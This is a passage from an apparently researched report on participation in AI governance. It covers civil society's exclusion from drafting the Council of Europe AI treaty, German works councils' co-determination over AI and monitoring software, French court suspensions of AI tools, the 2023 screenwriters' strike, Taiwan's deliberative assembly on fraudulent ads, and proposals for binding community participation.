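The Council of Europe's AI treaty is the best-documented case of organisers excluding participants who were able to take part. A preparatory committee worked on it from 2019 to 2021, and civil society observers attended every meeting for two years, according to *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), written in protest by leading members of the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

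In September 2022 the United States, which had a seat but no vote, proposed limiting the drafting group to states that might join the treaty. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation, attended the January meeting. Its *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) states that nobody formally approved the proposal but the minutes presented it as approved. The Council of Europe's own record, however, treats it as a decision.

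In January 2023, six observer organisations, including AlgorithmWatch and Fair Trials, asked the committee to reconsider and let them join the drafting group or at least watch it silently. Four member states supported closer observation. The UK and the EU then suggested keeping the group closed, according to ICC, and the other governments agreed. Whatever happened in September, the governments made this choice deliberately. At the same meeting they gave four more organisations observer status, which let them comment on the text but not watch the drafting.

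The chair, the Swiss diplomat Thomas Schneider, argued that civil society had already shaped the preparatory work and that involving it did not mean opening every discussion. He proposed instead that each drafting session fall between two plenaries, and that observers could suggest wording at both. They would receive the new draft within days of each session, with reasons for the changes. Officials later gave Hoxtell further reasons: a closed group would work faster and speak more frankly, and negotiating positions had been leaking. According to a Euractiv report quoted in Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence*, the United States wanted to keep countries' positions from becoming public.

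Schneider also appealed to long-established practice, but the precedents conflict. According to Verfassungsblog, the Council's cybercrime convention was the model for closed drafting, but civil society took part when the Council later updated its privacy convention.

Schneider's procedure was better on paper than most consultations, which rarely give participants repeated drafts with explanations, but it worked less well in practice. The drafting group's documents were confidential, so organisations had trouble consulting their own members, and the timetable left them little time to comment. They often repeated their written points aloud in plenary to make sure governments had noticed them. Interviewees told Ki and colleagues that they had gone from participants to observers who could only react.

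Companies were also outside the drafting group, but this hurt them less because most governments already wanted the same thing they did, a treaty of broad principles without direct new duties for companies. Business attendance at the plenaries fell considerably after July 2023.

### What the closed room changed

In an open letter that ARTICLE 19 reprinted as *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*, civil society organisations and experts demanded that the treaty cover the public and private sectors equally and have no blanket exemption for national security and defence. The treaty met neither demand. It automatically covers public bodies and companies acting for them, but lets each state choose how to deal with other companies, and it exempts national security.

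They did win some smaller points. According to Hoxtell, these included a requirement to assess AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and a statement that security work, though exempt, should still respect human rights law. A government official confirmed that their arguments had influenced negotiating positions.

Even with seats in the drafting group, observers would probably not have won their two main demands, binding rules for private uses of AI and coverage of national security. American negotiators said from the beginning that they could accept binding rules only for public uses, and the Commission had no mandate to include national security. The United States had also wanted to cover national security, and it lost that argument despite its influence. But observers would have learned which governments opposed what, and could have pressed ministers at home before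 those governments settled their positions. Governments worried about leaks presumably wanted to avoid this.

The preparatory committee had recommended covering public and private bodies alike, as De Capitani points out. But the committee was only giving advice, and governments tend to go further in advice than in binding commitments, so they might have weakened the treaty even with every observer present.

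So far the concessions have gained the Council of Europe little. By October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, including the United States, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. It needs five ratifications to take effect. Hoxtell thought it highly unlikely that the United States would ratify under President Trump. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the treaty's principles to private companies, which gives campaigners part of what they wanted there. The EU will do this through the AI Act, which binds companies there regardless of the treaty.

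### Barriers in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Arab region

Many organisations never get far enough to be refused a say in AI governance. Only 17 per cent of respondents to the CIVICUS survey said their organisation tried to influence how others develop, use or regulate AI. About a third wanted to, and nearly half did no such work.

Respondents outside Europe and North America described obstacles that European groups rarely face. International meetings require visas and expensive travel, and the discussion is usually in English, which an organisation in Jordan named as a limitation. Some meetings offer no way to join remotely. Even when remote access is available, a group in South Sudan may have no reliable connection, and groups elsewhere may find data too expensive. A Ugandan organisation said that it could not afford expertise or attend the forums where it might have gained some,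 because they were also too expensive.

Money would remove only some of the barriers to participation. An organisation in Afghanistan told CIVICUS that it avoided advocacy on AI because of security concerns, and another respondent feared that governments would shut down or intimidate groups that criticised police surveillance. A travel grant does not protect people from reprisals when they get home. Organisers could help more by accepting anonymous submissions and offering interpretation, and could do both without extending deadlines.

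Poorly funded groups can still win against industry. Brazilian organisations with far fewer resources than the companies successfully resisted an early AI bill that industry favoured. Lawmakers then took up a more comprehensive bill. When CIVICUS described the campaign, that bill had not passed and companies were lobbying hard against it.

### Telling the three explanations apart

Late and thin participation looks much the same whatever causes it. The explanations can be separated only by what happens when circumstances change.

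| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Cases that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of capacity | Groups take part more and change more once they have staff and money | Groups with one expert on the EU standards committee; many CIVICUS respondents |
| Pressure for speed | Everyone loses time, and the organiser restores the missing steps if the deadline moves | The early comment rounds on the EU Code of Practice |
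| Legitimacy without constraint | The organiser refuses openness that would cost little, but still advertises the participation | Canada's sprint; partly the Council of Europe |

Most cases fit more than one row. The Code's legal deadline explains its short early comment periods, but not why the drafters offered no further draft for comment after missing that deadline. Canada's government refused to extend a deadline it had set itself, then credited the submissions in its strategy. It seems to have wanted legitimacy, though it also had reasons to hurry.

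Lack of capacity can't explain the Council of Europe's decision, because the excluded groups had already attended two years of meetings. Speed explains why governments might not want more people proposing amendments, but not why they refused silent observers, who would have taken up no time. The desire for frank talks explains that refusal better, though it doesn't fit neatly into any of the three explanations. Governments find it easier to compromise in private, but also to abandon a position their citizens support, so a sincere wish for frankness can have the same effect as a wish to avoid constraint.

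The best evidence of motive would be internal papers or staff accounts of what managers asked for. Changed deadlines are a more practical test. If the EU's standards bodies let drafts skip the final vote only to save time, they should be willing to hold those votes now that lawmakers have postponed the rules.

### Whether more money and time would be enough

The better-resourced cases suggest that money and time improve participants' input more than they increase participants' power over decisions. Canada's People's Consultation offered more time and help than the official sprint, and Amsterdam's Participation Council knew the city's welfare model in detail, but neither could enforce its main demand.

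In the Council of Europe case, many of the same groups took part before and after 2022, probably with similar budgets, and they say they lost influence when they lost access. This is weak evidence, since the work also moved from advice to negotiation, but it suggests that an organiser who controls access can sideline even a capable group.

Resources probably matter most to people who already have some power. Another paid expert on the EU's standards committee could delay a weak clause, and a full-time employee could help Oakland's commission get the records it needs to review police technology. The same employee would achieve less for a group that can only submit comments.

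EDRi is assessing its small grants during 2026. The assessment may show whether the money made EDRi's members more resilient, but not whether it changed any decision. To find that out, researchers would have to compare similar consultations, some with paid participants and longer deadlines and some without, and count the objections that changed the final text in each.

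## Arrangements that give participants binding power

An employer in Germany usually needs its works council's agreement before it installs software that can monitor staff. Employees elect a works council to represent them within a workplace, separately from any trade union. If the two sides can't agree, a committee with an independent chair decides, so the employer can't overrule the council on its own.

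### What German works councils can co-decide

The right comes from section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, which the Federal Ministry of Justice publishes in English. It applies when an employer introduces or uses technology "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". Germany's Federal Labour Court has long read this to include any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer's purpose. For example, a call centre may buy call transcription software to get better notes. If the transcripts also show how long each agent spent with each customer, the works council's right applies.

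The use of AI does not by itself trigger this right. A 2021 reform, covered in Digital Policy Alert's *Implementation of Works Council Modernization Act including requirements for AI use*, amended the Act to mention AI explicitly, but employers only have to consult the council on general plans to use AI at work.

| What the employer does | What the works council can do |
|---|---|
| Introduces a device that can monitor staff | Co-decide; the committee settles a deadlock |
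| Sets guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss, even if AI helped draft them | Refuse approval; the committee settles a deadlock |
| Changes the work so much that staff lack the skills for it | Co-decide on training; the committee settles a deadlock |
| Plans to use AI in working procedures | Get information early and give its views |
| Rejects the council's proposals for protecting jobs | Demand reasons, in writing if the workplace has more than 100 employees |

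In a deadlock over monitoring software, either side can call in the conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and together they choose the chair. If they can't agree on one, the labour court appoints the chair. The chair votes only if the first vote is tied and the members have discussed the matter again. If one side refuses to turn up, the others decide without it. The committee's decision has the same force as an agreement between the two sides, and either side has two weeks to argue in the labour court that the committee exceeded its powers.

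This is co-decision, which falls short of a veto. The works council can hold up the software until there is an agreement or a ruling, and it can ask a labour court to stop an employer who goes ahead without one. But the chair may side with the employer. Because the chair may also side with the staff, the employer has a reason to offer a concession first, such as a promise not to use the data in dismissals.

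Works councils also have resources that most participants in earlier sections lacked. The employer pays for the council. When a council has to assess AI, the law treats an outside expert as necessary, though the council and the employer still have to agree on the details. In return, the council may not call a strike, and its members must keep business secrets.

### Private accounts and restructuring

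An employer in Hamburg published guidelines that let staff use ChatGPT through private accounts obtained at their own expense. The group works council asked the labour court to make the employer block ChatGPT, according to Littler, the law firm that obtained the decision. The court refused in January 2024. According to SHRM, an association for human resources staff, the court held that the guidelines only governed how people did their work, which is outside co-determination, and that a private ChatGPT account was not a device for monitoring staff.

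Employment Law Worldview's *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council* describes this as one of the first court rulings in the area. The ruling depends heavily on its facts because, as the law firm SKW Schwarz points out, the works council had already agreed to rules on browsers. An employer that bought its own licence and could read the logs would probably need an agreement with the works council.

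Still, the ruling gives employers an incentive to let staff use private accounts, which avoids negotiation but is worse for data protection. This is a large gap if the German trade union federation DGB (2026) is right that more than half of employees already use AI at work, often unofficially.

A second gap concerns timing. Under German law, a conciliation committee can make binding decisions on monitoring software, but it can only mediate over a restructuring, which the employer may carry out even if the talks fail. A railway company planned to merge departments and introduce new software, with dismissals and transfers to follow. On 31 August 2026 the regional labour court in Cologne ruled that the committee could not take on both subjects against one side's wishes if the AI systems were themselves part of the restructuring. According to the court's reasons, as quoted in Albrecht's *LAG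 Köln* (2026), a binding vote on the software would otherwise let one side force the restructuring through or prevent it.

The court expected the works council's rights over the software to apply once the restructuring talks had succeeded or failed. This is a fair reading of a law that leaves the big business decisions to the employer. But by then the company may have planned its departments around the software, and the works council will have more say over how the company uses it than over whether to have it.

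### How well co-determination works

The best-documented success is at Deutsche Telekom, where co-determination produced an AI manifesto, a roadmap and a flexible agreement on IT systems. A model agreement from Ruhr-Universität Bochum cites the case as evidence that companies can combine co-determination with openness to innovation. It also warns that works councils in small and medium-sized firms often lack the time to study the technology, because few or none of their members get time off from their ordinary jobs. Telekom is a huge company with an experienced works council, so its success is weak evidence of what happens at a typical firm. Fewer than half of Germany's private-sector employees have a works council.

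Austria has a stronger rule for some systems. According to *Austria* (2023), a report by the EU agency Eurofound, monitoring that affects human dignity is unlawful without the works council's consent. But an older Eurofound report, *Works councils oppose electronic surveillance*, found that employees and works councils made limited use of the country's data protection rights at work, often because they lacked expertise.

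Employers complain that the German system is slow. They want to limit and speed up works councils' involvement in some cases to gain more freedom to act in crises and restructurings (dpa-AFX, *Arbeitgeber*, 2026). The metalworkers' union rejected the idea (dpa-AFX, *IG Metall*, 2026). In December the employers' and union federations agreed on a joint position on AI's economic opportunities but not on co-determination (*DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung*, 2026).

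Supporters also see limits. In *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*, Ernesto Klengel (2026), who directs a labour law institute at the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation, tells an audience of works council members that councils do their best but that rules above company level will be essential. If hundreds of councils negotiated separately over the same product, they would duplicate a lot of work, and the weaker ones would get worse terms.

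### The French right to delay

French employers must consult their social and economic committee, a body of elected staff representatives, before they introduce new technology. The committee's opinion doesn't bind the employer. If the committee misses the deadline, the law treats its opinion as negative, and the employer can still go ahead.

CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA* describes a dispute that began in January 2024, when a company told its committee about several new AI applications but insisted that it had no duty to consult. The committee sued in June, and the company opened a consultation in September. In November the committee went back to court because the company was already using the applications. The company replied that they were only in a pilot phase.

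On 14 February 2025 the court in Nanterre, near Paris, ruled that the pilot amounted to "a first implementation" and suspended the tools until the consultation closed. It was the first French ruling on the use of AI within a company, according to Mondaq.

A consultation normally delays deployment by about a month, or two months if the committee appoints an expert, according to Mondaq's *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation*. This company spent 13 months arguing and then had to switch its tools off, so consulting the committee at the start would have saved it time.

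When to consult is a difficult question. Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), a legal journal, asks whether employers should consult the committee about the trial itself or wait until afterwards, when it could use the results. Little is known about the effects before a trial, but the employer has usually made up its mind by the end of it. The obvious solution is to consult twice, briefly before the trial and thoroughly afterwards, but employers would not welcome this.

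Other committees have used the same route. France's highest civil court had already confirmed that judges may suspend a measure until the employer consults the committee (Cour de cassation, 2024). In July 2025 a court in Créteil did so at the publisher Infopro Digital, whose managers had argued that generative AI was not a new technology. CMS's *L'IA suspendue* notes that this was the first ruling to expressly treat generative AI as a new technology. The company had to turn off its generative AI tools or pay €1,000 a day, according to SNJ, a journalists' union, and owed each committee €5,000 in damages.

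The threat of a ruling can be enough to make a company pause new software. CS Group France paused two new products after its committee sued over them and before the court had decided, according to the order from the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre (2026). But committees do not always win. A Paris court saw no need for a new consultation over an improved version of France Télévisions' human resources chatbot, and in February 2026 another Paris ruling let an employer introduce Microsoft's Copilot 365 without consultation (CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important*). Judges have mostly favoured consultation but have been less consistent about giving committees an expert, according to CMS's *Déploiement de l’IA*.

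The law professor Grégoire Loiseau thinks the courts have gone too far. In the France Télévisions case, the judge also ordered consultation on a generative AI platform, while admitting that its effects on staff were not yet precisely known. Loiseau objects in CMS's *Intelligence artificielle* that a suspicion of risk is not enough. A committee can hardly prove a tool's effects before examining it. But Loiseau has a point, because about 800 employees had been using this one for months and someone could have studied the effects on them.

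He also argues that a suspension makes sense only if the employer can still take the opinion into account. Nobody seems to have checked whether the employers in these cases did so. The rulings are good evidence that staff can delay AI tools, but they don't show that the tools were better afterwards. The disputes have also continued. In September 2026 a union at RATP, the Paris transport operator, issued a formal warning over what it called a failure to consult staff representatives on AI, according to ActuIA's *IA à la RATP* (2026).

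### What a strike won for screenwriters

Workers who can strike can also get binding limits on AI without a special law. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, the union for American film and television writers, asked the studios to restrict AI. The studios rejected the proposal and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology.

The writers then went on strike for 148 days. Under the agreement that ended the strike, AI-generated text could not count as a writer's work or reduce a writer's credit and pay. Studios could not require writers to use AI, and had to tell them if any material they were given was AI-generated. The agreement also required the studios to meet with the writers twice a year. The studios had first offered only consultation and conceded more only after the strike began, which is unusually clear evidence that the writers' power made the difference.

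The agreement did not settle whether companies could train AI on writers' scripts, and it could not bind technology firms that had not signed it. In December 2024 the union was still urging the studios to take legal action against AI companies that had used the scripts. The writers also went without work for nearly five months during the strike. They could win because the studios needed their labour, whereas people whom a welfare office scores for fraud have no labour to withhold from it.

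Participatory design began with unions. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) traces it to Scandinavian researchers of the 1970s and 1980s who wanted workers to have more control over their jobs. In Norway, the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Iron and Metal Workers' Union, whose members studied the systems their employers were planning. In 1975, the national union and employer federations signed an agreement that gave workers information and a say on new computer systems, and let them elect "data shop stewards" to deal with the subject.

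Some later projects were less successful. In UTOPIA, researchers and Nordic graphic workers' unions designed newspaper layout software, but it never did well commercially. A union can help design a good tool without having the power to make employers buy it.

American companies adopted participatory design too, but mainly to improve office products and cut costs. Birhane and colleagues write that this did little for participants. The companies held workshops without the bargaining, which probably explains why so much participatory AI now consists of workshops.

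### Taiwan's assembly on fraudulent advertising

In early 2024, fake advertisements in which celebrities seemed to recommend investments were a common fraud on social media in Taiwan, and AI made them easier to produce. The Ministry of Digital Affairs sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, inviting people to discuss the problem. It then chose participants to match the population. On 23 March, 447 of them met online in groups of about ten, on a Stanford University platform whose software managed speaking turns.

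According to Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, their proposals included requiring platforms to verify who was behind an advertisement and to pay a victim's losses if they ran one without checking. If a foreign platform ignored the rules, the government would gradually slow its traffic. Tang reports that more than 85 per cent of participants supported the package.

The assembly had no formal power, but parliament passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act that July, less than four months later. The law makes large platforms verify advertisers, disclose who paid for advertisements, and label those that use AI-generated images of people. Platforms that breach their duties can be liable for victims' losses.

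The assembly probably deserves only part of the credit for the close match. A 2023 law had already imposed similar duties for investment advertisements, including shared liability, so officials did not need the public to suggest them. The ministry also wanted to act and had organised the assembly itself. The assembly most likely helped by showing that a cross-section of the public supported strict rules, which made it harder for platforms to present them as an attack on free speech.

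Tang has said that advertisements of this kind later fell by more than 90 per cent. But fraudsters can move to private messages, so the fall in advertisements may overstate the fall in fraud. Compliance was also imperfect, and in May 2025 the ministry fined Meta NT$1 million for failing to disclose who was behind some advertisements.

Participants had no control over how the government used the law either. In December 2025 it ordered a one-year block on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app, citing fraud cases and the company's failure to respond. Opposition politicians called this censorship. The assembly had discussed slowing platforms down, but it is not known whether its members would have supported a block.

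### The case for binding power

Taiwan's assembly recommended something the government already wanted, but the argument for binding power is about advice the organiser doesn't want, especially advice that would be hard to follow. Amsterdam's advisers wanted the city to remove variables from its welfare model and to stop the project. The city made the first change, which was easier, but not the second. If organisers follow advice only when it is easy, advisers will have least influence over the decisions that matter most to them.

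Binding power can also improve a consultation before anyone exercises it. An employer that needs the works council's agreement to introduce software has a reason to explain it early and find out what would make it acceptable. If the employer only had to collect comments, it could meet that requirement with a vague presentation the week before launch.

Fairness is another argument for binding power. The organiser of an AI system often gets the savings while other people suffer from its errors, and it seems wrong that those people can't refuse it. Medical ethics gives patients a right to refuse, so a doctor who is sure that an operation would help still needs the patient's consent.

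The comparison is weaker for groups, because a patient who refuses an operation decides only for herself, while a tenants' association that blocks software for allocating flats also decides for applicants who might have got a flat sooner. Individual refusal avoids this problem where it is practical. For example, a claimant could ask for a human caseworker without affecting anyone else's claim.

People can sometimes refuse a developer because they own something it needs. Birhane and colleagues describe how Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018, enough to build speech recognition. They kept the recordings from outside companies and insisted that any technology built with them must directly benefit Māori people. Their leverage was a little like that of the AI companies that could refuse to sign the EU's Code of Practice. Most people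 scored by an algorithm have no such leverage, because the agency using it already holds their records.

### Objections to binding power

Participants are usually not elected, so voters can't remove them, and they may not be typical of the people they speak for. Birhane and colleagues point out that an invitation to take part never reaches everyone and tends to miss the worst-off, such as people with little time or low literacy. Giving a veto to whoever turns up would therefore empower the best organised.

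Works councils address the first complaint because employees elect them, but they are accountable only to employees. A bank's staff might accept software that treats customers harshly as long as it doesn't measure staff performance. Random selection, as in Taiwan, gives a fairer cross-section of the public, but the sample may include hardly anyone from a small group that bears most of the harm.

Lack of expertise is easier to fix. Participants can hire experts, as German works councils do, and they often know things about a system's effects that its engineers don't. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Position* that in fields such as healthcare and aviation, communities could set the goals while specialists handle the technical details. But goals and technical details are hard to separate. Choosing whether a cancer-screening tool should miss fewer tumours or raise fewer false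 alarms is both a technical decision and a judgement about what matters.

The hardest objection to binding power is that a small group could block what most people want. Suppose a hospital tool would help 10,000 patients a year, and a panel of 20 residents vetoes it because they distrust the company that makes it. Keeping the old system harms those patients, and the panel doesn't have to answer to them. But a majority may also be content with a system because its errors fall on other people. Someone has to decide which of these situations applies, and neither the panel nor the organiser is well placed to do so.

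Birhane and colleagues add that some decisions belong to democratic institutions. Rules that the state enforces by coercion, for example, need a stronger source of authority than a workshop, and participation that a private company organises can't replace democratic politics. This is a strong argument against letting a company's user panel settle a question of public policy. It is weaker against works councils, because an elected parliament gave them their powers, limited those powers to certain subjects, and can take them away, so it remains responsible for the decisions it delegates.

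### Options between advice and a veto

A duty to give reasons is the mildest option. German employers already have one when they reject a works council's proposals for protecting jobs. It requires little effort from the organiser and gives participants an explanation they can criticise or take to a newspaper. But an organiser can usually justify a decision it has already made.

A right to delay is stronger. It gives participants time to find allies or better evidence. It puts the most pressure on an organiser in a hurry, but a patient organiser can wait it out. The power should end on a fixed date, because if participants can keep renewing the delay, they effectively have a veto.

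Participants who can go to a court or regulator can have the rules enforced independently, as when a Dutch court banned the welfare fraud system SyRI. Courts can only apply the law, so they can rule that an employer failed to consult, but not that a lawful tool is a bad idea. Cases are also slow and expensive, so this option works best for groups with a budget.

Elected bodies could keep the final decision but make it harder to overrule participants. For example, a city could require a two-thirds vote to approve a surveillance tool that its advisory board opposes. Under such a rule, San Diego's 5 to 3 vote to keep its licence plate readers in 2025 would have failed. Oakland's 7 to 1 vote to approve its contract, against its commission's advice, would still have passed. These outcomes seem about right for a rule meant to stop councils from easily dismissing advice while keeping unelected volunteers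 from governing a city.

### Proposals for binding participation

Mushkani and colleagues argue for a "Right to AI", a right for communities to help govern the AI systems that shape their lives. They adapt Arnstein's ladder into four tiers, in which control rests with developers selling to consumers, private organisations that take some feedback, government, or citizens. They want citizens to own training data through local trusts and to oversee AI through assemblies.

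The paper is vague about how citizens would get this power. It proposes local AI councils that begin as advisers and "may gain decision-making authority" over time. San Diego's and Oakland's boards also began as advisers and still are. The paper also puts citizens on a tier above government, which overlooks Birhane's point, since voting for a government is one way citizens make decisions.

Mushkani and colleagues reply to critics that local bodies would complement central regulation, and that good procedures for resolving conflicts could limit local bias. Their nine case studies only modestly support this. In the best of them, donors, volunteers and charities helped design an algorithm for distributing donated food. In a test on past data, the algorithm sent more food to poorer areas than human staff had. This is good evidence that participants can design a fair system, but it doesn't show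 what happens when participants want to stop a system.

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a Participation Ledger, a shared record that links what participants contributed to what developers changed. In its example, residents notice that an image generator for planning keeps leaving out wheelchair-accessible paths. The ledger records the complaint, the repair, and a test that developers must run on every new version. If a later version fails, a representative of the residents can issue a "capability voucher" to pause that function until the developers fix it. Participants can also earn credits when their tests catch a fault.

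Repeating the test is the best idea here, because it stops a company from fixing a problem for the launch and reintroducing it a year later. The voucher works only where the organisation using the system has agreed to honour it, in its own rules or in a contract. A city willing to let residents pause its software could do so without a ledger, although the record would make it harder for the city to break its promise unnoticed.

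So far Mushkani has checked that the format can store the necessary information and has compared it with documents from four urban AI projects. Only one of the four reported how it paid participants, and none fully recorded which contributions led to which changes. Nobody has yet used the ledger to run or pause a public service. Mushkani acknowledges that it could also create problems, such as exposing people who complain or rewarding low-quality contributions.

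Work in Montréal has tested some methods for gathering people's views. Mushkani's doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI* (2026), describes a two-year project in which 30 community organisations helped create a dataset of preferences about images of public spaces. Mushkani used the dataset to adjust an image generator and asked residents to compare the results with the original model's. More than half of the 2,100 judgements (1,100) were neutral. Of the rest, 700 favoured the adjusted model and 300 favoured the original.

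These studies tested whether a model can learn what residents like, and the thesis's system for governing city AI is still a proposal. A small trial would be fairly easy to design. A city could let a randomly chosen panel pause one low-risk tool for 30 days, require officials to respond in writing, and leave the final vote to the council. It could run the same process for a similar tool that panelists could not pause, then compare what officials changed in each case.
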